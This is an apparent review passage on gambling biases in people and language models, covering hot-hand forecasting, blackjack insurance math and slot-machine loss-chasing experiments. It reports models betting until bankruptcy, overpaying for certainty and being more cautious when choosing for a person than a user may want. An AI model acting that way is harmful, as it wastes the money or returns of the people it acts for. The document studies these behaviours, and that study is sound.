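When a forecast is about numbers rather than wins and losses, the equivalent of a hot-hand belief is expecting the latest value to persist more than it does. Bini and colleagues tested this with a series in which each value is *ρ* times the previous one, plus random noise. When *ρ* is 0 the values are independent, and when it is 1 each value is the previous one plus noise. If *ρ* is 0.2 and the latest value is 30, the best forecast is 6. A forecast of 18 would be best if *ρ* were 0.6, so it overestimates how much the latest value persists.

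The researchers showed each model a chart of 40 past values and asked it to forecast the next two. They then revealed one more value and repeated the question, for five rounds in all. They used 100 series for each of six values of *ρ* and calculated the *ρ* implied by each model's forecasts.

GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the study classes as smaller models, overestimated persistence, especially when it was low. People make the same error in this task. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true values. All six models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

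Even the larger models were accurate only in the basic task. When they forecast five steps ahead, they overestimated persistence, as people do. They also did worse when the prompt described the process in detail, although this information does not affect people's forecasts.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave a similar task to Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model from 2025, but showed the past values as numbers instead of a chart. They measured overreaction by comparing how much the model revised a forecast with how wrong the revised forecast was. For independent values the coefficient was −0.456, meaning that when the model raised a forecast by 10, the outcome fell short of the new forecast by an average of 4.6 more than when it left the forecast unchanged. When *ρ* was 1, the coefficient was −0.260. A perfect forecaster would have a coefficient of zero in both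 cases.

Gao and colleagues asked for the expected change from the latest value, which may explain part of this. A model that always answered "no change" would score −0.5 on independent values, close to Qwen's score. But the same answer would score zero when *ρ* is 1, so it can't explain the −0.260. The model may have expected the latest movement to continue, or its forecasts may have been noisy. Noise also pushes the coefficient below zero, because a forecast that is too high by accident increases both the revision and the shortfall.

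### Stock returns and simulated markets

Qwen3-32B forecast higher returns for stocks that had recently done well. Gao and colleagues gave it the last twelve monthly returns of companies in the S&P 500, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. If the latest return was 10 percentage points higher, the forecast was 3.9 points higher. The same difference a month earlier raised the forecast by 1.1 points, and in earlier months by much less. In the historical data, shares that had just done well tended to fall back slightly the following month, the opposite of the pattern in the model's forecasts. Gao and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Chen, Green, Gulen and Zhou, which found that ChatGPT-4 also favored recent winners when ranking stocks.

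An asset with a known value offers a cleaner test. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had fourteen models trade a share in a simulated market. The models included GPT-4o Mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 70B, all old by now. The share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period, cash earned 5% interest, and the rules fixed the share's final redemption price, so it was worth 14 throughout. The models still expected recent price rises to continue. When the previous period's return was 10 percentage points higher, their forecasts were on average 1.2 points higher for the current period's return and 6.1 points higher for the return over the next ten periods.

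Ouyang and Sui treat the growth over longer horizons as an extra error. But some growth is natural because a longer forecast adds up the returns of many periods. The expected gain per period is smaller at longer horizons.

Expecting a price to keep rising is also not always a mistake when other traders expect the same. In these markets, an excess of buy orders over sell orders predicted higher prices in the next period. On average, prices rose above 14 and later came back towards it. It could therefore be sound to forecast that a rise would last one more period, but a forecast of ten more is harder to defend.

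The size of the mispricing also depended on the model. When all the traders were copies of Llama 3.1 70B, the price was typically about 11 away from the true value of 14. With the newer Llama 3.3 70B, the price stayed close to 14.

### When an agent writes down a lesson from bad luck

Some agents keep written notes on past tasks and read them before the next one. A chance result could then affect later decisions long after it should have stopped mattering. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, October 2026) tested this with eleven models and 256 made-up office tasks, such as exporting sales records. Each task offered two tools that did the same job at the same cost, and a long record showed that one was more reliable. In one example, the better tool had worked in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240.

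A scripted agent used the better of two tools, which failed by chance. The model being tested wrote a lesson from this run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system for agents. A fresh session of the same model then saw the tools' records, the report of the failure and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. The one failure hardly matters, because adding it to the record in the example lowers the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, still well above the other tool's 60.4%.

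When the prompt said that the previous run had failed, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson in memory and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note in its place. When the prompt said that the previous run had succeeded, they chose it 0.2% of the time with the same lesson in memory, so neither the failure nor the lesson had much effect alone.

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool, whether the better one had failed or succeeded. Opus wrote in one lesson, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)." Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 3 to 5 percentage points. The table gives the other six models' rates of choosing the worse tool after the chance failure. The last two columns show the results of two changes Nakayashiki made to the instructions for writing lessons. One added a note to judge the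 decision by what the agent knew beforehand. The other used the same instructions after successes and failures and allowed the answer that nothing needed to change.

| Model | Standard lesson | Irrelevant note | Judge the decision | Same instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
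| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

Across all eleven models, the two changes lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5% and 3.1%, respectively. Neither had much effect on Mistral Large 4. Nakayashiki didn't test whether the changes would also stop an agent from learning that a tool had really broken.

Not all of these choices were clear mistakes. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the record included a statement that failures were independent, and 18 points in the other half. Without that statement, a recent failure could be a sign of a continuing fault, although the lesson added no information about the tools that the model couldn't already see.

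Good luck had no comparable effect. When the scripted agent used the worse tool and happened to succeed, the models chose that tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. A general belief in streaks should have an effect after both good and bad luck. Nakayashiki suggests that the memory system's instructions may be responsible, because after a failure they require the model to explain what went wrong and how to prevent it. Three of the lessons printed in the paper recommended switching tools after an error during a run, and the model misapplied this advice to the start of the next run, which doesn't require a belief that the tool will keep failing.

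### Belief or a habit of text prediction?

A model may continue a streak because it has learned to continue patterns in text, without expecting anything about the coin or the share price. Lists, tables and computer code are full of such patterns, and next-token prediction rewards a model for continuing them. Habits learned this way can affect answers where they shouldn't. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which models did better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even in tasks where its likelihood was irrelevant.

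The evidence on streaks is mixed. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had models choose repeatedly between options, one of which occasionally produced a large gain or loss. The models avoided the risky option after a large loss and nearly always chose it after a large gain, but the reaction had almost disappeared a round later. People's reactions rose and fell over many rounds. An updated estimate of the odds should affect choices for more than one round, so the models' reaction looks more like a response to the latest item in the prompt.

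Simple copying can't explain all the results. The smaller models in Bini and colleagues' task were given a chart, so they had no string of numbers to continue in the first round. In Nakayashiki's test, the models moved away from the tool they had just read about, and the effect was smaller where the failures were recorded as independent. This would be expected if the models' choices depended partly on what the failure meant, although the comparison is between different sets of tasks.

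In Ouyang and Sui's markets, the models' forecasts matched their trades much more closely than human investors' forecasts match theirs. Ouyang and Sui offer a simpler explanation than the models acting on their beliefs, which is that the model reads its own forecast when it writes its order. Researchers could test this by changing the forecast before the model places the order. If the order followed the altered number, the written forecast would be driving the trade. If the order stayed the same, the forecast and the trade would more likely both come from how the model had processed the price history.

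A second check would be to present the same streak both as a list of five results and as the sentence "the last five results were all wins". The model's tendency to predict another win should weaken without the list if it comes from a habit of continuing lists, but not if it comes from an expectation about the machine.

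## Insurance bets: paying too much to remove a risk

The gambler's fallacy and the hot-hand belief are mistakes about what will happen next. People can overpay for insurance without making any such mistake. A blackjack player may know the exact odds of an insurance bet and that it loses money on average, and still buy it to feel safer.

In blackjack, players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. Tens, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, so they are all called "tens" here. An ace counts as 1 or 11. The best hand is an ace with a ten, called a blackjack. It pays 3 to 2, so a $10 bet wins $15.

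The dealer has one card face up and one face down. When the face-up card is an ace, the casino offers insurance, a side bet of up to half the original stake that pays 2 to 1 if the hidden card is worth ten. Suppose a player has bet $10 and insures for $5. If the dealer has a blackjack, the player loses the $10, wins $10 on the insurance and breaks even. Otherwise, the player loses the $5 and the hand continues.

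### What insurance costs

A single deck has 16 tens among its 52 cards. Suppose the player has seen only the dealer's ace and two cards of their own, neither of them a ten. All 16 tens are then among the 49 unseen cards, and the expected value of a $1 insurance bet is

2 × 16/49 − 1 × 33/49 = −1/49,

a loss of about 2 cents. The bet gets worse if the player holds tens, because the dealer can't have those cards. Casinos often use six decks, where the player's own cards matter less but the bet is still a losing one.

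| Player's hand | Tens among the 49 unseen cards | Expected value, one deck | Expected value, six decks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tens | 16 | −1/49 (−2.0%) | −6.8% |
| One ten | 15 | −4/49 (−8.2%) | −7.8% |
| Two tens | 14 | −7/49 (−14.3%) | −8.7% |

A 20 made of two tens is the worst hand to insure, though many players think it is worth protecting. The insurance bet depends only on whether the dealer's hidden card is worth ten, and holding two tens makes that less likely.

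Insurance can also increase the amount a player loses. If the hidden card isn't a ten, the player loses the $5 and may still lose the hand, for a total loss of $15 instead of $10. Only a player with a blackjack avoids this risk.

### Even money

When a player has a blackjack and the dealer shows an ace, the casino usually offers "even money", an immediate win equal to the stake. A player who declines wins 1.5 times the stake if the hidden card isn't a ten, and gets the stake back if it is. One ten is in the player's own hand, so 15 of the 49 unseen cards are tens and 34 are not. Declining is therefore worth

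1.5 × 34/49 + 0 × 15/49 = 51/49 ≈ 1.04

times the stake, compared with a sure 1. On a $10 bet, even money costs the player about 41 cents on average.

Taking even money is the same as insuring a blackjack. A player who bets $10 on the hand and $5 on insurance always ends up $10 ahead. If the dealer has a blackjack, the hands tie and the insurance pays $10. If not, the hand pays $15 and the insurance loses $5.

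### When insurance is a good bet

If *p* is the chance that the hidden card is a ten, each dollar of insurance has an expected value of 3*p* − 1. The bet is profitable when *p* is above one third. Cards that have already left the deck are therefore a legitimate reason to change the bet. In the single-deck example with no tens in hand, seeing one more card that isn't a ten makes the odds 16 in 48, which is exactly fair. Seeing two makes them 16 in 47, and the player should take the insurance. In general, someone who has seen *t* tens and *n* other cards from *d* decks should insure when

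*n* > 4*d* + 2*t*.

Card counters track this kind of information. The usual advice never to insure is for players who look only at their own hand and the dealer's face-up card.

A player may also have good reason to pay for less risk. Economists often model this by assuming that each doubling of wealth is equally valuable, which is also the assumption behind the Kelly criterion. Under this assumption, a player with $1,000 who has a blackjack on a $10 bet should pay at most about 2 cents to remove the risk, far less than the 41 cents that even money costs. Even money becomes worthwhile only when the bet is more than about 19% of the player's money.

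Ordinary insurance also costs more than it pays out on average, but it covers much larger losses. Suppose someone has $350,000, of which $300,000 is a house with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is $300. Under the same assumption about wealth, insuring the house is worth up to about $680. Most blackjack players who insure a $10 bet are protecting themselves from a loss that would hardly affect them.

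### How often gamblers take it

For *Experience, Values, Beliefs, and the Sociocultural Context in Gambling Decision Making* (2004), Bennis spent more than a year and a half among blackjack players in Las Vegas, Indiana and Prague, both as a dealer and as a player. In a survey on strategy, 56% of players said they never took insurance when they didn't have a blackjack, and 3.7% said they always did. These figures are self-reported, and on another question, about splitting a pair of tens, Bennis found that the answers didn't match what experienced players did at the table.

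Even money was more popular than insurance among both beginners and experienced players. A few players told Bennis that they would never insure a blackjack but always took even money, although the two have identical results. Bennis thinks most players don't know this. Kahneman and Tversky's participants were inconsistent in much the same way, choosing differently when the same final sums were described as gains or as losses.

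Players didn't seem to learn from experience to refuse these bets. Bennis estimated that insurance and even money together cost the most experienced group 0.09% of the money they bet, compared with 0.06% for beginners. These estimates are rough because they rely on converting answers such as "usually" into percentages. Both losses are small compared with the roughly 1.3% that beginners lost through bad decisions about splitting pairs.

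The players' reasons were mostly about certainty and regret. Las Vegas players often called even money "the only sure thing in Vegas". When Bennis told one player that even money was the worse bet, the player already knew, and said the point was to avoid feeling bad if the dealer had a blackjack. Regret may also explain why many players who usually refuse insurance take it with a 20. According to Bennis, insurance cuts the chance of losing money on that hand from 36% to 18%, and most of the remaining losses are only half the stake.

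It's debatable whether paying to avoid regret is an error. A player may reasonably give up 41 cents to avoid being miserable for an hour. Bennis argues that avoiding risk is a weaker excuse for people who play for thousands of hours, because their good and bad luck largely even out, though risk may still matter to someone who lives from week to week and bets large sums. An agent betting for someone else would need some reason to think that person wanted to pay for peace of mind.

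Some players may also insure because they overestimate the chance of a ten, which is an error of belief rather than preference. Bennis describes a common rule of thumb, assuming the next card will be a ten, that often works well for other decisions. With six decks the true chance is about 31%, so overestimating it by less than 3 percentage points is enough to make insurance look profitable.

### Do language models take insurance?

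No published work appears to measure how often language models take blackjack insurance or even money. Thomas Taylor's blackjack benchmark compares models' moves with basic strategy, the best play for each combination of the player's hand and the dealer's face-up card. Finxter's *Stop Testing LLMs with Poetry*, which describes the benchmark, reports that models tend to make consistent mistakes, such as doubling their bets too often or surrendering too early. The article mentions five moves (hit, stand, double, split and surrender) but not insurance. Wolff (2025) tested GPT, Gemini and Claude at blackjack in a student project, *gAImble*. Its program has the models recommend one of the same five moves, according to the code description in the project's Ecosyste.ms entry.

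*InsurAgent* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to estimate how likely people are to buy flood insurance. An accurate model would have to predict people's mistakes too, so its predictions are weak evidence of what it would buy itself.

A test could present the same choice to a model in three wordings: as even money, as insurance on a blackjack, and as a plain choice between a sure $10 and a 34 in 49 chance of $15. Different answers would show that the wording mattered. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) trains small models on the same decisions in different wordings, including insurance and betting. Researchers could also ask the model how likely the dealer's hidden card is to be a ten, to distinguish a belief error from a preference error.

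The test would need some cases where the standard advice is wrong, because a model could have memorised "never take insurance". For example, if a blackjack paid 6 to 5, declining even money would win an average of 1.2 × 34/49, or about 0.83 times the stake. The player should then take even money, which pays a guaranteed 1 times the stake. A model that still declined would probably be repeating the advice without checking the numbers.

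### Older models and sure sums

Bini and colleagues provide the closest evidence on older models. Their sixteen questions include several choices between a sure result and a gamble. The table covers the four large models among the twelve they tested, and counts the questions on which more than half of a model's answers were rational or human-like. The last column shows how often the models accepted a bet with an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100.

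| Model | Belief questions answered rationally (of 10) | Preference questions answered like people (of 6) | Accepted the $110/$100 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 | 100% |

The bet is worth $5 on average, so refusing it gives up 5% of the amount at risk, slightly more than the 4% that even money costs. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on the belief questions but refused the bet most often.

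Among the twelve models, newer ones answered belief questions rationally 41 percentage points more often than older ones, but answered preference questions rationally 23 points less often. Larger models were also rational more often than smaller ones on belief questions, by 24 points, and less often on preference questions, by 33 points. A model's knowledge of the odds would therefore have been a poor predictor of whether it would pay too much to remove a risk.

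The way a choice was described also affected what the models chose. On Kahneman and Tversky's pair of problems, all four large models always took the sure $500 gain, but all except Llama 3 70B always gambled when the same final sums were described as losses. Taking even money sounds like accepting a sure gain, while buying insurance sounds like making a payment, so models that choose this way might treat the two differently, as Bennis's players did.

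One question resembled insurance at a fair price. It offered a choice between a sure loss of $5 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000. It also offered the same choice with gains. People typically gamble when they could win and pay the $5 when they could lose. None of the four large models ever gave this pair of answers. Bini and colleagues scored the two answers together, so their results don't show how often a model paid the $5.

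Telling the twelve models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility raised their average share of rational answers by only 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. The increase on belief questions was only weakly significant. Telling the models to think like an ordinary retail investor lowered the share on preference questions by 3.9 points.

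More detailed help did not work better. On three of the preference questions, adding a step-by-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not improve the answers. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, reduced rational answers by 29 points.

### Current models

Newer models seem less willing to give up expected tokens for certainty in simple gambles. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens (points in a game) or nothing and a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15 tokens. They estimated the sure amount that each model valued as much as the gamble. It was 7.6 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. A model that cared only about expected value would also score 9.5 if it took the sure option when both were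 worth 10. In this task, OpenAI's full-size models became more rational about risk over time, unlike the models in Bini and colleagues' preference questions. The smaller versions changed less steadily. The value for the smallest, nano, fell from 9.0 tokens at GPT-4 to 7.1 at GPT-5.4, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within half a token of ignoring risk.

Several current models still gave up money for certainty when the gambles were in dollars instead of tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues used gambles that were equally likely to pay half or one and a half times their expected value. When the expected value was $10, GPT-5.6 Sol gave up almost none of it, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 5%, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 10%. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol gave up about 8%, Opus and Gemini 15%, and Sonnet 24%.

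Caution is harder to justify with $10 than with $10 million, which few people could treat as a small sum. Under the earlier assumption about wealth, giving up 5% on the smallest gamble would suit someone with only about $15, while someone with $1,000 should give up about 1 cent. This is the best available evidence that some current models overpay to avoid small risks. It doesn't show that they would take even money, which costs 3.9% of the expected value, because the odds are different and their training text probably includes advice about blackjack.

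Some models were more cautious when the prompt said that they were choosing for a person. Kimi K3 valued the token gamble at 7.8 tokens for a person and 9.6 when the tokens were its own. Claude Opus 5 valued it at 8.0 and 9.1. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no such difference. The extra caution may be a sensible guess about what people want, since most people dislike risk, but it would lower the average return for a user who wanted to maximize it.

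Models sometimes give the same reasons as Bennis's players. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, took a guaranteed payment over a 1% chance of a huge prize and mentioned "a 99% chance of regret". Grok 4.20 chose the gamble because of its expected value. Regret may not be the real cause of Gemini's choice, since talk of regret is common in human writing about gambles. The study also found no significant correlation between models' answers to a survey about risk and their choices between lotteries, so asking a model whether it is cautious is a poor way to predict which lottery it will choose.

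Mikaelson and colleagues also tested more realistic decisions, including some where a bad result could be disastrous. Models were often cautious in these scenarios. Rewording the prompt hardly changed their choices when a bad result triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, but it changed them much more when a bad result meant only less revenue or fewer trips.

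## Loss chasing: betting more after losing

Unlike insurance buyers, who pay to avoid a loss, loss chasers take more risk to win back what they have lost. Loss chasing is harder to measure than a bad insurance bet because this motive is part of its definition. Betting records show whether a player took more risk after losing, but not why.

Continuing to play after a loss is loss chasing only if the player takes more risk than before. On a machine where players lose an average of ten cents per dollar bet, someone who bets $10 every round and never leaves will eventually go broke without ever raising the bet. Loss chasing also differs from sunk-cost reasoning, which means continuing with something because of the money, time or effort already spent on it. For example, a gambler who stays until closing time so as not to waste a long drive to the casino may make only the smallest bets allowed.

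The bet-to-balance ratio can also rise after a loss even when the stake stays the same. A $10 stake is 10% of a $100 balance. If it loses, the next $10 stake is 11.1% of the remaining $90, and after two more losses it is 14.3% of $70. A higher stake in dollars is therefore clearer evidence of chasing than a higher ratio. But a player who varies the stake at random will also often raise it after a loss, so researchers need to compare how often the player raises it after losses and after wins.

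### Doubling the stake

The best-known way to chase losses is to double the stake after each loss. Suppose a player with $100 tries this on the slot machine from Lee and colleagues, which pays three times the stake 30% of the time. The player starts with a $5 bet and plans to stop after the first win.

| Round | Balance before | Stake | Bet-to-balance ratio | Overall profit if this round wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
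| 1 | $100 | $5 | 5.0% | $10 |
| 2 | $95 | $10 | 10.5% | $15 |
| 3 | $85 | $20 | 23.5% | $25 |
| 4 | $65 | $40 | 61.5% | $45 |

The player makes a profit about 76% of the time. The other 24% or so (0.7⁴), the player loses four bets in a row, for a total of $75. The remaining $25 can't cover the next stake of $80, so the plan fails.

On average, the player stakes $35.52 over these rounds and loses a tenth of it, or $3.55. Someone who bet $5 each time and stopped at the same points would lose $1.27 on average. Doubling makes a small profit likely, but it also brings a larger average loss and a real chance of losing most of the money.

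### The slot-machine experiments

The main evidence that language models chase losses comes from Lee and colleagues' experiments. Much of what people know about these experiments comes from news coverage of the paper's first version, which tested four models. Ynetnews' *Top AI models show signs of real gambling addiction, mimicking human behavior*, for example, listed the four incorrectly, splitting Claude 3.5 Haiku into two models and leaving out GPT-4.1-mini. The latest version, for the NeurIPS 2026 machine-learning conference, tests several simpler explanations and covers six models, all of them small or old by now.

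Each game began with $100, and in every round the model could bet or stop. The stake was fixed at $10 in half of the games, and in the other half the model chose its own stake of at least $5. The prompt included recent results and a note of any run of losses.

Lee and colleagues also varied the prompt with five optional additions: a request that the model set itself a target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the win rate. The 32 possible combinations, each used with two betting rules, gave 64 conditions. Each model played 50 games in each condition, or 3,200 in total.

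| Model | Bankrupt, $10 stakes | Bankrupt, chosen stakes | Average chosen stake | Average rounds, $10 stakes | Average rounds, chosen stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $23.5 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $10.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.8 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $17.6 | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.0 | 9.0 | 28.5 |
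| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $23.8 | 3.8 | 7.7 |

The large difference between the first two columns is partly due to arithmetic. Losing $100 in $10 bets takes at least ten rounds, and most of the models usually stopped long before that. They could hardly have gone bankrupt in those games, however badly they estimated the odds.

### Three measures of risky betting

In the first version of the paper, Lee and colleagues defined three measures for a game with *n* bets:

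betting aggressiveness = (1/*n*) × sum of min(stake / balance, 1)

loss chasing = (losses followed by a higher stake) / (losses followed by another bet)

extreme betting = (bets of at least half the balance) / *n*

They combined these measures into an "irrationality index" with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The index correlated strongly with bankruptcy (0.77 to 0.93, depending on the model), which is unsurprising because staking a large share of the balance is the quickest way to lose it all. The latest version reports the measures separately and scores loss chasing on a continuous scale.

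Only the loss-chasing measure depends on the previous result. A player who stakes everything in the first round gets the highest possible score for aggressiveness and extreme betting, even though there is no earlier loss to chase. Gemini went bankrupt 769 times when it could choose its stakes, and loss chasing cannot explain about two in five of those bankruptcies, because 320 came from a single large first bet.

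In the first version's streak data, the four models were more likely to raise their stakes after winning than after losing, which also suggests that loss chasing was not the main pattern. On average, they raised their stakes after 7 to 10% of losing streaks, compared with 14.5% of the time after a single win and 22.0% after five wins in a row. Part of this difference may be harmless, because a player with more money can raise the stake without betting a larger share of their balance.

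LLaMA is more likely to have been chasing losses. When it chose its stakes, its bet-to-balance ratio tended to rise during a game, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 between the round number and the ratio. When stakes were fixed at $10, so that only a falling balance could raise the ratio, the correlation was 0.11. The difference probably overstates how much LLaMA's choice of stakes raised the ratio, because many more of the games with chosen stakes ended in bankruptcy, and a balance falling to zero raises the ratio even if the stake stays the same.

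### What the models wrote about losing

Loss chasing depends on a motive, so the models' explanations are relevant, though they may not give the real cause of a bet. In one game from the first version, GPT-4o-mini wrote that "a win could help recover some of the losses", then staked its last $80 and went bankrupt. The model raised its risk and gave a reason typical of loss chasers.

Lee and colleagues searched all the games for such reasons, using a list of phrases such as "recover", "win back" and "regain". In five of the six models, the share of decisions after a loss that contained these phrases was 5 to 18 percentage points higher when the model chose its stake. But this method counts a phrase as loss chasing even when the model is warning against it. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1-mini wrote, "we might be tempted to increase the bet to recover losses faster", and then pointed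 out that this could use up the money.

### Giving both groups the same maximum bet

A model that chooses its stake may go bankrupt more often only because it can bet more than $10. To test this, Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum stake. One group had to bet exactly that amount or stop, while the other could bet any amount up to it. They tested three models with maximums of $10, $30, $50 and $70, running 50 games in each group with all five additions in the prompt.

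Bankruptcy was higher with chosen stakes in all twelve comparisons, and in ten of them the difference was too large to put down to chance. The other two were at the $10 maximum. These are the results at $70:

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed → chosen | Games with any bet, fixed → chosen | Average stake, fixed → chosen | Bet again after first loss, fixed → chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% → 40% | 36% → 100% | $70.0 → $20.8 | 0% → 100% |
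| GPT-4.1-mini | 2% → 56% | 64% → 100% | $69.4 → $26.2 | 37% → 100% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 20% → 62% | 100% → 100% | $64.5 → $47.9 | 57% → 98% |

The models went bankrupt more often when they chose their stakes, although they bet less each time. This is possible because a player who loses $70 and leaves with $30 is not bankrupt, while one who keeps making $20 bets may lose everything. The two GPT models often refused to bet $70, and GPT-4o-mini had no losses in 34 of its 50 games, so their low bankruptcy rates with fixed stakes are weak evidence of how they handle losses.

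Gemini gives a fairer comparison because it bet in every game. On average, it played 2.9 rounds and staked $188 per game with fixed stakes, compared with 5.9 rounds and $282 with chosen stakes. The larger total staked could explain part of the gap in bankruptcy. When Lee and colleagues counted only bankruptcies before a model had staked more than $100 in total, Gemini's bankruptcy rate was 12% with fixed stakes and 26% with chosen ones. Three other comparisons, including one with none of the five additions, showed a smaller gap in the same direction. With only 50 games per group, none of the four differences is convincing alone.

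The results also depended heavily on the prompt. Without the additions, two of the three models never went bankrupt at any maximum, whether or not they could choose their stakes. Being able to choose a stake was therefore not enough to make those models bet recklessly.

### Choosing once and choosing again

The clearest experiment separates choosing a stake from being able to change it. Lee and colleagues ran it on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model with the most bankruptcies. They began with a fixed stake of $70, then let the model choose one stake for the whole game, then let it choose again every round, and finally raised the maximum to $100.

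| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average stake | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $70 | 2% | $67.8 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Chosen once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.6 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Chosen every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.9 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Chosen every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.1 | 100% | 15.1 |

Letting a model name its stake once made little difference. Letting it choose again raised the bankruptcy rate from 5% to 85%, even though the average stake fell. Lee and colleagues conclude that bankruptcy came from betting again after a loss rather than from large stakes.

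This describes continued play more than it describes loss chasing. When LLaMA could change its stake, it always bet again after its first loss, and a player who never stops will go broke on this machine even if every bet is the same size. Raising the stakes would make that happen sooner, but the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed to the bankruptcies. Another experiment could let the model lower its stake after a loss but not raise it. A large drop in the bankruptcy rate would point to chasing, while a rate still near 85% would mean the cause was a failure to stop.

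After losing $70, a player with fixed stakes has $30 left and must bet all of it or leave, while a player with chosen stakes can bet $5. The option of a small bet may make it easier to keep playing, which gives the player more chances to lose.

These explanations are hard to separate with this slot machine because any bet on it is a mistake, regardless of earlier results. A machine that won 40% of the time would be more informative. The Kelly stake would then be a tenth of the balance, so a player with $100 should bet $10 and, after losing it, $9. Continuing to play would be correct, and researchers could look specifically for stakes that rose after a loss, when they should have fallen.

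### Setting a target

In a second game run by Lee and colleagues, asking models to set themselves a target made bankruptcy much more common. Each round, the models could leave or choose one of three gambles, which differed in risk but all lost ten cents per dollar on average. Across GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-3.5-Haiku, the average bankruptcy rate doubled from 24% without a target to 48% with one. The two open models were much less affected. LLaMA's rate rose from 7% to 11%, and Gemma's stayed at about 11%.

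A player who needs to reach a target can have good reason to bet large amounts. Suppose a player has $100, needs exactly $200, and can get it only from the slot machine. Betting $10 at a time succeeds about a quarter of the time. Betting just enough to reach $200 with one win, or the whole balance if that still falls short, succeeds about 45% of the time. The second strategy does better because it bets less money in total, and the machine keeps an average of a tenth of what is bet. Under this strategy, a player who loses the first $50 bet stakes the other $50. The bet-to-balance ratio then doubles from 50% to 100% after a loss, which looks like loss chasing even though the bet is a good way to reach the target.

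Betting more after losing is harder to justify for the models because nothing required them to reach $200. They chose their own targets, and could have picked $100 and left at once. Repeatedly raising a target also removes the stopping point it provides. Counting only targets that a model stated outright, Lee and colleagues found that models raised theirs in 25 to 37% of the games where the prompt asked for one.

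Some targets were the model's starting balance. With $66 left of its original $100, Claude-3.5-Haiku wrote that it wanted to finish with at least $100 and needed "to gain $34 or more". Earlier losses shouldn't affect how attractive the next gamble is, but they do when the player is trying to break even.

### Playing a poor gambler

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 gambled for longer when it played a poorer person, which might look like loss chasing. The model played up to 50 rounds as someone with $10,000, $500 or $50. The rich gambler stopped after 1.1 rounds on average, the middle one after 7.8 and the poor one after 37.4. The poor gambler's average bet was $6.74, or 13.5% of the starting balance, compared with 4.5% for the middle gambler.

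The study links these results to Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people take more risks when they face a loss. But the poor gambler started with little money rather than losing it. The prompts also largely prescribed the result, with instructions for the rich gambler to "avoid unnecessary risk" and for the poor one to "take calculated risks".

The model's behavior during the games fits loss chasing poorly. It rated the risk from 0 to 100 every round, and the poor gambler's rating hardly changed as the game went on. The poor gambler's bets were also consistently small.

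One of the machines would have rewarded loss chasing. The chance of doubling the stake started at 40% and rose by 5 percentage points with each loss, up to 80%. After three straight losses the chance was 55%, so the next bet had a positive expected value. GPT-4.1 wasn't given this rule, but a player who discovered it would have been right to bet more after losing.

### Stating the odds and showing an example

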